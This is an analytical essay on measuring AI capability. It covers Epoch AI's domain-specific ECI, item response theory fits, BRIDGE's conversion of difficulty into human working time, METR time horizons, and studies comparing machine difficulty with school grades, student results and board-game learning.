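A model can be better at mathematics than its general score suggests. To measure this, Epoch AI also publishes an ECI for mathematics and one for software engineering. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, these versions keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate only the models' capabilities, using only the benchmarks in that domain. A model needs results on at least two of them. (A cybersecurity version works differently, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.)

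A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. Before the switch to the Bayesian version, for example, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166 and a record mathematics ECI of 170. But Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that its software ECI was only 164. Claude Fable 5.1 had a lower general ECI, 164, but a higher software ECI, 167.

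Epoch AI warns against plotting the two versions over time to see whether AI is improving faster at mathematics or at software, because the method makes both rise at the same overall pace as the general index. Suppose, for example, that the best models gain 10 general ECI points in a year, and the log odds of their scores on a mathematics benchmark rise by 2. The general fit then gives that benchmark a slope of 0.2. To convert the models' progress on the benchmark back into ECI points, the program in effect divides 2 by 0.2, which gives 10. If mathematics had improved only half as fast, the log odds would have risen by 1 and the slope would have been 0.1, so the result would still have been 10.

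The slope absorbs the difference in pace, so the versions can't show whether a whole field is improving faster than others, which forecasters of dangerous capabilities often want to know. They can still show that a developer's models have gone from weak to strong at software compared with their general level, or that one model has made a sudden jump.

### How much one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues assume that a single number can describe a model's capability. They say this is false, but they adopted the assumption to see how well the simplest version would work. One test compares actual benchmark scores with scores predicted from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

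Those are good results for such a simple formula, but the scores being predicted had already helped to determine the capabilities, difficulties and slopes, so the results don't show how well the formula would forecast new scores. The fit also had 253 free parameters to reproduce 1,324 scores. The averages leave out the benchmarks with the fewest results, which include many of the newest.

The errors also follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in software projects, the predicted scores were too high for models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into coding and Google DeepMind more into images.

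In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for such patterns across the whole table. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

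The first component accounted for about half the variation. The benchmarks that contributed most to it ranged from science questions to programming and all had positive weights of similar size, so a model that scores high on this component is good at most things. Burnham compared the other components with those of random data of the same shape. The second was borderline significant, and the rest were no larger than chance would produce.

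Models with a high value on the second component did well at carrying out tasks on a computer and badly at vision and advanced mathematics:

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company (office tasks) | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse (using a computer) | 0.37 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment (a factory-building game) | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
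| VPCT (physical reasoning from pictures) | −0.28 |
| VideoMME (understanding video) | −0.35 |

Burnham showed the weights to a colleague, who said "it's Claude". The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is where the name "Claudiness" comes from.

The evidence for this second component is fairly weak. Most models had no scores on most benchmarks, so Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. That probably makes models look more alike than they are, and may exaggerate the first component. Researchers also disagree about how many components there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three separate abilities in language models and one by Ilic that found only one.

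For forecasting, the reason for the large first component matters more than the exact number of components. In what Burnham calls a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham sees Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

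If the contingent picture is right, a benchmark's difficulty partly measures how much work developers have put into that kind of task. The difficulty estimate would stay useful as long as they divided their effort the same way. It could mislead badly if they began to train heavily for a task they had neglected, or stopped training for one because of its risks. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Such a model could therefore do a dangerous task while its ECI is still well below the task's estimated difficulty.

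Developers can also train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. To look for signs of this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading developers report in their own announcements with benchmarks they don't report. Estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences of that size. The researchers therefore found no clear evidence of gaming across models in general, but Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

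### Why new benchmarks look too hard

The index is least reliable for the newest and hardest benchmarks, which interest forecasters most. Ho and colleagues think it probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. Most scores on them are near zero, on the flat part of the curve, where large differences in capability barely change the score.

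An invented example shows how sensitive the estimate becomes. Two models with capabilities of 2.2 and 2.5 score 2% and 5% on a new benchmark. The curve that passes through both points has a difficulty of 3.4. Now suppose the weaker model's score had been one percentage point higher or lower:

| Weaker model's score | Stronger model's score | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 3.0 |
| 2% | 5% | 3.4 |
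| 3% | 5% | 4.2 |

On a benchmark of 100 questions, a chance error of one question would move the difficulty estimate up by 0.7 units, two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or down by only 0.4. A real fit is steadier because it uses more models and penalizes large values, but scores near zero still give little information about where the middle of the curve lies.

Because of this bias, forecasters who use a new benchmark's estimated difficulty to predict when models will succeed on it will tend to predict too late a date. The Bayesian version of the ECI gives a range for each difficulty, so forecasters can at least see when an estimate is uncertain. Evaluating more weak models would do little to improve the estimate. It improves mainly when some model starts to score well, and by then much of the warning time has passed.

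Another weakness is that the fit uses each benchmark's average score, so a benchmark counts the same however many questions it has. MMLU, with about 16,000 questions, counts as much as a test with a few hundred. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entered them separately, its results would count twice, although the models had answered the same questions. The weight of each subject in the "general" score therefore depends partly on how benchmark makers grouped their questions. In Burnham's data, for instance, FrontierMath appears twice, once for Tiers 1–3 and once for Tier 4.

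This does not seem to have distorted the broad trend. When Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped random groups of benchmarks, the median rate of progress was almost the same as with the full set. But mathematics and reasoning are probably overrepresented throughout the collection, and dropping benchmarks at random would not correct that.

Ho and colleagues would like to refit the index to individual questions once enough question-level results are available. This would remove the problem of arbitrary splits and let forecasters see how difficult a single task is. At present, a benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model should score 50% on the whole set, so a forecaster worried about one task in that set cannot tell whether a model at that level would pass it.

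## Translating machine-derived difficulty into human working time

Item response theory can show that one task is two units harder than another, but not whether the harder task takes a person a morning or a month. The units are arbitrary, so to interpret them an analyst has to tie the scale to something measured separately from the models' passes and failures. Human completion time is the obvious choice because METR has already timed people on many of the tasks that models attempt.

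If the conversion works, forecasters can estimate human working times for hundreds of benchmark tasks without paying anyone to do them. If machine-derived difficulty follows human time closely, that would also mean human time was already a reasonable guide to difficulty, and there is less need to replace it.

### From passes and failures to minutes

*BRIDGE*, which Fengyuan Liu, Jay Gala and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the conversion task by task. Liu and colleagues began with a response matrix covering five sets of tasks:

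| Tasks | What counts as a pass | Human times available |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 170 software and research tasks | Success in at least half of a model's attempts | A time for every task |
| SWE-bench Verified: 500 real software issues | The repaired program passes its tests | Four broad bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours |
| MLE-bench: 38 machine-learning competitions | A valid entry, an above-median entry or a medal, each counted as a separate item | None |
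| GDPval: work tasks from 44 occupations | At least 4 out of 5 from an AI judge, Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Cybench: cybersecurity challenges | The model finds a hidden string of text | Time until the first human solution in the original competition |

About half the cells, 51%, contained a result. The researchers fitted the two-parameter formula to the whole table without using any human times.

The researchers then used METR's 170 timed tasks to fit a straight line relating the logarithm of human time to difficulty. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.81. Human time increased about 2.26 times with each extra unit of difficulty, so it doubled every 0.85 units, and a task three units harder should take a person about eleven and a half times as long. The researchers used this line to estimate a human time for each task in the other four sets.

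This last step requires the other tasks to be on the same scale as METR's, which depends on the few models that attempted both. *BRIDGE* lists six models with results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified. Only one, GPT-4o, had results on both METR's tasks and Cybench, and none had attempted METR's tasks and either MLE-bench or GDPval. The position of the Cybench challenges on the time scale therefore depends on GPT-4o and on a longer chain of comparisons through SWE-bench Verified.

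Liu and colleagues tested whether gaps in the table mattered by deleting results at random and refitting the formula. Even after they removed 70% of the results, the new difficulties had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the originals. This suggests that random gaps have little effect, but the real gaps are not random. Most of the AI systems in the table had results only on SWE-bench Verified, and random deletion does not show what would happen if the few models linking it to other benchmarks were unusual.

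### Checking the converted times

SWE-bench Verified and Cybench both include some record of human time, so the researchers could compare their converted times with it. On SWE-bench Verified, the converted times rose from each time band to the next and matched the bands better than any alternative the researchers tried.

On Cybench, 92.3% of the converted times were between half and twice the recorded human time, but the R² was only 0.45. Both can be true only if the recorded times did not vary much. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, guessing the same mid-range time for every challenge would have been within a factor of two about 80% of the time. The method's improvement over that constant guess would then be only about 12 percentage points.

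One likely reason for the narrow range is that Liu and colleagues used only challenges that at least one model had solved. Cybench as a whole runs from challenges that people first solved in under 5 minutes to ones that took over 24 hours, and the ones no model solved were probably among the longest.

METR's times and first-solve times also come from different kinds of people. METR's times are for people who know the field but are new to the task, while a first-solve time is that of whoever finished first in a competition. A line fitted to METR's times should somewhat overestimate how long the fastest competitors take, so the close match on Cybench may be partly luck.

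The comparison with simpler methods is more convincing. The first of these methods used raw success rates instead of item response theory, again converting them into time with METR's tasks, and it underestimated human time on both benchmarks. The problem is the same as with tasks X and Y. The models with results on METR's tasks ranged from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while most of those on Cybench were newer, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so their pass rates made the Cybench challenges look shorter than they were.

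For the second, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 a description of each task and asked how long it would take a person. On SWE-bench Verified the estimates were close together, so the long tasks barely stood out. On Cybench both models got the order roughly right but guessed much too long. The benchmark's difficulty label was in the prompt, which gave them some help with the order. The prompt also specified an experienced person working alone, while the recorded times belong to the fastest solvers, which would explain part of the overestimate.

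MLE-bench has no human times to check the converted times against. Liu and colleagues note that the converted times follow a sensible order, with a valid entry taking the least time and most medals taking between 4 and 64 hours. But a model that wins a medal has also submitted a valid entry, so medals could hardly have come out easier than valid entries, whatever the true human times were.

### Converting a model's score instead

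The same line converts a model's ability into a time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The best model of late 2025 had a horizon of roughly two hours by this method, and horizons had doubled about every six months. At an 80% success rate, the longest horizon was about 40 minutes.

How much the horizon shrinks when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80% depends on the kind of task. *BRIDGE* gives a slope of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval's. A model with a 50% chance of completing one METR task should have an 80% chance on another that takes people about 1.3 times less time. On GDPval, the second task would have to be about 2.8 times shorter. Models with the same two-hour horizon can therefore differ considerably in the length of task they complete reliably.

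Ho and colleagues make the conversion for whole models, without using individual tasks. They took the models for which METR had published horizons, used about 60% of them to fit a line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, and checked it on the rest. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. The answer comes out in minutes. GPT-4, at a capability of 1.60, gets about 4 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, gets about three hours. One unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, and a gain of 0.19 units doubles it.

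Combining benchmarks seems to have helped. When Ho and colleagues tried the same thing with one benchmark at a time, the median R² was 0.62 among the 18 benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, a high figure can easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than always guessing the average, even though it and METR's collection both consist largely of software work.

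When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's horizon. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, horizons would double every four months or a little longer.

These formulas describe the long-term trend better than they describe any single model. METR's horizons run from seconds to many hours, and over such a range a line can have a high R² while missing individual models by a factor of two. The news site Aigazine reported that in late 2025 Epoch AI used the ECI to predict horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, from a fit with an R² of 0.92. METR's measurements were about 3.7, 5.9 and 4.8 hours, so the model with the longest predicted horizon had the shortest measured one. METR's margins of error are wide enough that the true order could be different, but the ECI would have given a forecaster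 little help in comparing these three models.

The task-by-task method did better on one of these comparisons by placing Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Liu and colleagues suspect that the difference from Epoch AI's ranking comes from the choice of benchmarks. This is plausible because software work dominates their table and Claude models tend to be strong at it. Their two-hour horizon for the best model was still less than half of what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

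Anthropic publishes a version of the ECI that includes some of its internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99 between that index and the logarithm of METR's horizon. It predicts horizons for Claude Mythos Preview of 40.3 hours at 50% success and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR could not have confirmed the first figure, because the longest task in its collection took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. METR (2026) had already said that the collection contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

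METR then measured an early version of the model and found an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, well below the prediction. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* argues, perhaps rightly, that this was not a fair test, because the index score belonged to the later version that Anthropic launched, which did substantially better on some cybersecurity tests. But when Anthropic recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, the predictions for the launch version fell to 33.8 and 4.6 hours. The R² above 0.99 did not reflect that choosing different benchmarks could change the predictions by a sixth.

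### People on the same scale

Human test scores offer another anchor. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected published scores of people on the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues had used, entered each group of people in the table as if it were a model, and estimated its capability:

| People tested | When the best AI models passed them | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | Late 2022 | 0.55 |
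| Skilled generalists | Early 2024 | 1.54 |
| Individual experts in the field | 2025 | 2.54 |
| Committees of such experts | Not yet at the time of the study | 2.97 |
| Top performers | Not yet at the time of the study | 4.53 |

Domain experts, most of whom had or were working toward a PhD in the subject, performed as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's performance was between that of the individual experts and that of the committee.

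These numbers are based on very little data, with only two to four scores for most groups. One of the scores for skilled generalists is 40% on a mathematics benchmark, from a single computer science PhD student. The top performers' level comes from two scores of 90%, one from the best GeoBench player and the other from a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Lab projects that AI models will reach this level by October 2027, but advises readers to treat the date with caution.

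The sensible order also appeared only after the Lab had removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense and simple visual reasoning. With all 38 included, average humans ranked above domain experts. Average humans had mostly taken tests that were easy for people but hard for machines, so the fit counted their scores as success on difficult tasks. The data also lacked their scores on the hardest science tests, which would have lowered their ranking. When the Lab filled some of the gaps with guessed scores, most of the expert groups moved back above the average humans, who still ranked too high.

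The Lab kept the benchmarks on which human and machine difficulty seemed reasonably aligned, so the table isn't evidence that they are aligned in general.

The conversion into time also doesn't fit the human scores. The formula from Ho and colleagues turns the domain experts' score of 2.54 into a time horizon of about two hours, but the professionals METR timed completed tasks that took them much longer. A person who scores as well as a model on short exam questions can keep working on a long project where the model could not, so the formula holds at best for AI models.

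### Why the two measures agree

*BRIDGE* reports an R² of 0.81 between human time and machine difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had already found an R² of about 0.8 on METR's tasks, using only each task's average success rate. *BRIDGE* used the same 170 tasks, and every model with results on them was one METR had tested, so its figure adds little new evidence that human time tracks machine difficulty.

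The finding is still important, and it weakens the case for replacing human time, at least for software. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reached a similar result with a larger version of METR's collection, with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each system's ability with a form of the Rasch model, then stretched and shifted the ability scale to match METR's horizons. The match was almost exact (R² = 0.996). METR's chart of horizons is therefore very nearly a chart of ability with its axis labeled in hours, and a forecaster would see the same trend in either.

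Nguyen and Fithian also checked whether the relationship between human time and difficulty is a straight line, by fitting a curve that could bend. The curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI systems than tasks that took 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the straight line did, mostly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

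*BRIDGE* converts difficulty to human time with a straight line and puts the typical task in both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval at around 4 to 15 minutes. Those times fall in the flat region, where a given difficulty is compatible with almost any human time from 2 to 30 minutes. The average over a whole benchmark might still be accurate, but the converted time of a single task in that range means little.

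The six-month doubling time raises a further problem, because the argument for it is partly circular. Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using a straight line, which runs as follows:

1. If capability grows exponentially, ability rises steadily with time, because the ability scale is logarithmic.
2. METR found that time horizons grow exponentially, so the logarithm of the horizon also rises steadily with time.
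3. Ability and the logarithm of human time should therefore be related by a straight line, and so should difficulty, which is on the same scale as ability.

The paper then uses the line to convert rising ability into hours, finds exponential growth, and describes this as independent validation of METR's trend. But METR's trend was one of the premises. Once the line is straight, any steady rise in ability must convert to exponential growth in hours.

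This reasoning is only partly circular. Difficulty was clearly related to human working time on METR's 170 tasks, which the method did not guarantee. The fit also makes no use of release dates, so it did not force ability to rise steadily from one release to the next. *BRIDGE* adds evidence that ability rose about 1.7 units a year, using benchmarks and models that METR's study had not covered. Converting those units into doublings of working time depends entirely on METR's timings. If people's times had risen threefold per unit instead of 2.26-fold, the same model results would have given a doubling time of about four and a half months.

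The method avoids timing people on each new benchmark, but any errors in the original timings carry over into its estimates. Nguyen and Fithian note that an expert supplied 29% of the human times in METR's larger collection, because METR had no usable measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated how much such errors matter. If the recorded times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The analysis did not test whether METR's more skilled testers got the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

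The growth rate is therefore more reliable than an estimate that a particular task equals, say, six hours of human work. The scale is least reliable for the longest tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest update, which still measures difficulty by human time. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Nguyen and Fithian warn that the line may not stay straight for such tasks and could turn flat or steep again beyond a day.

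Forecasters also cannot assume that a line fitted to software tasks holds for other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons for operating a computer through its ordinary interface were about 50 times shorter than in other fields. A line fitted to software tasks would therefore overestimate how long these tasks take humans by a factor of roughly 50. One possible reason for the gap is inaccurate mouse clicks. The makers of one of the two computer-use benchmarks traced 75% of failures to them. On tests of video understanding, human time hardly predicted models' success.

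A forecaster often does not need the conversion. If models have already attempted a task, comparing its difficulty directly with their abilities is simpler than converting both into hours, and it avoids adding the line's errors. Human time is more useful for a task that people have done and models have not, because the line can turn the known time into a rough difficulty. Liu and colleagues could have used this method to place the Cybench challenges they left out because no model had solved them.

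## Where machine-derived difficulty and human ratings disagree

Human completion time closely follows machine-derived difficulty on METR's software tasks, but forecasters seldom have completion times. They usually have a label, such as a school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3 or the tier of a hacking challenge. Researchers who compare labels such as grades and ratings directly with language models' results find much weaker agreement.

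### School grades and expert ratings

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They fitted the Rasch formula separately to each dataset, using the results of thousands of language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site for test results. They then compared the resulting order of the questions with the orders from various human-based measures, using rank correlation, where 1 means that two orders are the same and 0 means that they are unrelated.

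| Dataset | Questions | Models | Rank correlation with machine-derived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | Weakly positive for school grade, expert rating and the other measures |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | Mostly zero or negative; −0.28 for answer length |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 1,319 | 5,870 | 0.49 for number of reasoning steps |
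| MATH (competition problems) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 0.56 for answer length; −0.08 for number of reasoning steps |
| BBH (tasks chosen as hard for language models) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 0.42 for question length |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | −0.13 for answer length |

Most of the correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3. The few higher ones involved lengths and step counts, which require no judgment of difficulty, and these were inconsistent across datasets. School grades and expert ratings, which reflect someone's view of what is hard, had only weak correlations.

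Individual questions show how the two measures disagree. A third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of ARC for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B failed it. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam does to a river is in the easiest tenth. In a set of graduate-level science questions, one of the easiest for models is labeled "post graduate" and asks about a coating technique called high power impulse magnetron sputtering. The vocabulary makes the question look hard to most people, but the technique's name nearly gives away the answer because one of the options mentions "short, intense plasma pulses".

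Other mismatches come from the labels. A high-school statistics question in MMLU-Pro asks for the smallest sample that gives a 2.5% margin of error with 95% confidence. The usual formula gives 1,536.64, which rounds up to 1,537, but 1,536 is also among the ten options. The question is in the hardest tenth for models, and many high-school students would presumably make the same mistake. The "high school" label records when schools teach the subject, which is only loosely related to how many students get a question wrong.

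The comparison also leaves out most of the range of human labels. All of the MATH problems come from Level 5, the hardest level, so the results cannot show whether Level 5 problems are harder for models than Level 1 problems. Each dataset also has its own scale, so the rolling-ball question is hard only compared with other ARC questions and may still be easier for models than most graduate-level science questions.

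The machine-derived estimates are more reliable than the human ratings. When Kordi and colleagues refitted the formula to a random quarter of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed, as expected with more than a thousand models still in the sample. Two newer Qwen3 models that were not used in the fit also became steadily less accurate from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, which is stronger evidence. School grades barely correlate with that order, so they are unlikely to have predicted the newer models' results as well. Wrong answer keys do not explain much, since the researchers found only five in the hardest tenth of GSM8K.

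Kordi and colleagues also trained seven small models on one tenth of a dataset at a time. The models improved most on questions close in difficulty to those they had trained on. When the gap was large, training sometimes made them worse, including on easier questions. The researchers therefore warn against assuming that a model will do well on easy questions because it does well on a very hard benchmark.

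### Difficulty measured on real students

A fairer test of human difficulty would use students' results instead of labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, used questions whose difficulty test makers had measured in trials with students. More than 300 students had answered each medical question. The researchers gave the questions to 21 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5, and fitted the Rasch formula to the results.

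| Test | Questions | Rank correlation between student and machine difficulty | Questions that at least 90% of models passed | The same, among the third hardest for students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 667 | 0.13 | 76% | 70% |
| Cambridge English reading | 793 | 0.31 | 36% | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 1,338 | 0.30 | 46% | 26% |
| SAT mathematics | 1,385 | 0.39 | 55% | 32% |

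Even with real students, the correlations are low. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study by Park and colleagues that used 65 models and got a correlation of 0.35.

On the medical exam, how hard a question was for students made little difference to the models. Nearly all of them correctly answered 70% of the hardest third, compared with about 78% of the rest. Medical students find many questions hard because there is so much to memorize, which is much less of a problem for a language model. Difficulty for students mattered more to the models in mathematics.

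Almost all the disagreement came from the many questions that were hard for students but trivial for models. Among the third of questions that students found easiest, most models failed no more than 1.3% on any of the four tests. Forecasters who used student difficulty to predict when models would pass the test questions would therefore mostly have predicted too late a date.

Part of the low correlation is due to saturation. If nearly every model passes three quarters of the questions, the results show little about which of those questions are harder, so no measure of human difficulty could match their order well.

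Li and colleagues also showed the models each question with its correct answer and asked how difficult it was. On average, the ratings correlated with student difficulty at 0.28. GPT-4.1 did best at 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 reached only 0.34. The stronger models agreed more with one another than with the students' results, which the researchers call a "machine consensus". This consensus is about the models' ratings, not which questions they passed, but it means that a forecaster who asks several models for a rating is not getting independent views.

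The paper concludes that models' passes and failures match how difficult students find the tasks "even worse" than the models' ratings do. Its own averages do not support this, because both are about 0.28. Only the better raters' ratings match student difficulty more closely than the passes and failures do.

The models were also poor at rating how hard questions were for themselves. On average, a model rated a question it had failed as harder than one it had passed only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Greater capability may make the ratings worse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard reading and writing questions were for students, and that it labeled their difficulty less accurately than the older GPT-4.1.

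### Error for a test maker, information for a forecaster

The interpretation of a low correlation depends on whether someone wants to predict difficulty for people or for machines. A testing company wants to know how hard a new question will be for students, so if models pass a question that most students fail, their results are a poor guide. For a forecaster who wants to know how hard the question is for machines, the same result shows that the students' difficulty was the wrong measure to use. Li and colleagues, who write about educational testing, call the disagreement "misalignment". Kordi and colleagues, who study language models, conclude from a similar disagreement that human-based measures are poorly suited to their purpose.

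Test makers can estimate difficulty more accurately by making the models behave more like students. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US test that publishes the share of students who answer each question correctly. They told a language model to answer as a student in a particular grade and at one of four skill levels, and repeated this to simulate a class with a quarter of its students below the basic level and 15% at the advanced level. They then compared the simulated share of correct answers with the real one.

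Acquaye and colleagues' best correlations were 0.75 for fourth grade, 0.76 for eighth and 0.82 for twelfth, far above those of Li and colleagues. Li's team had also asked models to act as weak or strong students, but the models' accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. Li's team deliberately gave little description of such students, while Acquaye's team used the national test's account of what students at each level can do. The two teams also used different questions and models, so the prompts may not fully explain the gap.

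Acquaye and colleagues found that models weaker at mathematics tended to imitate students better, and suggest that strong models struggle to make realistic mistakes. Mathematical ability does not fully explain the differences between models, however. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B answered similar shares of the questions correctly on their own, 83% and 81%, but their correlations with real eighth-graders were 0.72 and 0.44.

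Language models contain a good deal of information about what students find hard, but extracting it requires suppressing the models' own abilities. Difficulty estimates from a simulated class are therefore of little use for predicting when machines will master a task. That prediction requires results from models performing at their full ability.

### A board game that models learned to play

Disagreement between people and machines may also be temporary. Epoch AI's EBR-bench seemed at first to be a clear example of a task that people learn with practice and models do not. Models repeatedly play the opening of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which a player can complete up to 21 objectives. An experienced person takes two to four hours per playthrough. The models take notes between playthroughs, and only the last playthroughs count.

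Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that the leading models showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs and scored far below an expert who had completed 20 objectives. A strategy guide from an experienced player helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. The models repeatedly made the basic tactical mistake of chasing objectives without first dealing with whatever was wearing them down. They lost 2.1 cards per round to fatigue, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for a random player.

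By December, the best models were scoring above the median person on average, and occasionally as high as the best person, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. They had done so since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. The comparison group was 13 people who could practice for up to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped when it found a way to exploit a card that bypasses much of the game's strategy, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning, not the discovery of a single trick.

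Models now learn from practice too. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. If anything, the comparison with people favors people, because Epoch AI measured their improvement starting from early playthroughs that they knew would not count, but told models in the two-playthrough condition to score as high as possible immediately.

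ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, shows a similar change. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

The real-time strategy game StarCraft: Brood War is a better current example of a remaining gap. Swerdlow ran 171 matches between AI systems for *Brood War Bench* and judged that none played beyond a beginner's level. A system based on GPT-6 Astra won all 18 of its matches, but it took only about 13 actions a minute. Older models often played as if the game would pause while they reasoned, and their opponents destroyed them in the meantime. Many people get past the beginner's level with practice. But *Brood War Bench* is one developer's test, and slow responses may explain more of the gap than an inability to learn.

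A forecaster who rated the difficulty of Earthborne Rangers by how people learn it would have expected models to improve with practice sooner than they did. A forecaster who treated the flat July scores as a lasting limit on machines would have made a worse mistake. The July results correctly showed that the game was beyond the models of the time, but they did not show how far beyond.

### Within one field and between fields

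Human ratings may be a poor guide overall to how hard tasks are for machines, or they may work well within a field, such as mathematics, and fail mainly when used to compare tasks from different fields.

The correlations seem to support the more pessimistic view. Kordi and colleagues and Li and colleagues made each comparison within a single test, and most of those tests cover one field. If human ratings worked well within a field, the correlation for SAT mathematics should be well above 0.39.

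But a single test covers a narrow range of difficulty, and this lowers correlations even when the underlying relationship is strong. The R² of 0.81 between human time and machine difficulty in *BRIDGE* corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Suppose that individual tasks depart from the line by the same typical amount everywhere. In a narrower set of tasks, the differences in human difficulty shrink and the departures do not:

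| Spread of human difficulty, compared with the full set | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 |
| One third | 0.57 |
| One fifth | 0.38 |
| One tenth | 0.20 |

METR's tasks take people between one second and thirty hours, a range of about five orders of magnitude. SAT questions probably cover about one, from perhaps half a minute to five minutes. That is a fifth of METR's range on a logarithmic scale, so we would expect a correlation near 0.38 even if human difficulty were as good a guide to SAT questions as to software tasks. The close match with the actual figure is partly luck, because the share of students who fail a question is a different measure from working time, and saturation also affects the correlation. Still, correlations of 0.3 or 0.4 within a test do not show that human difficulty is useless over a wider range.

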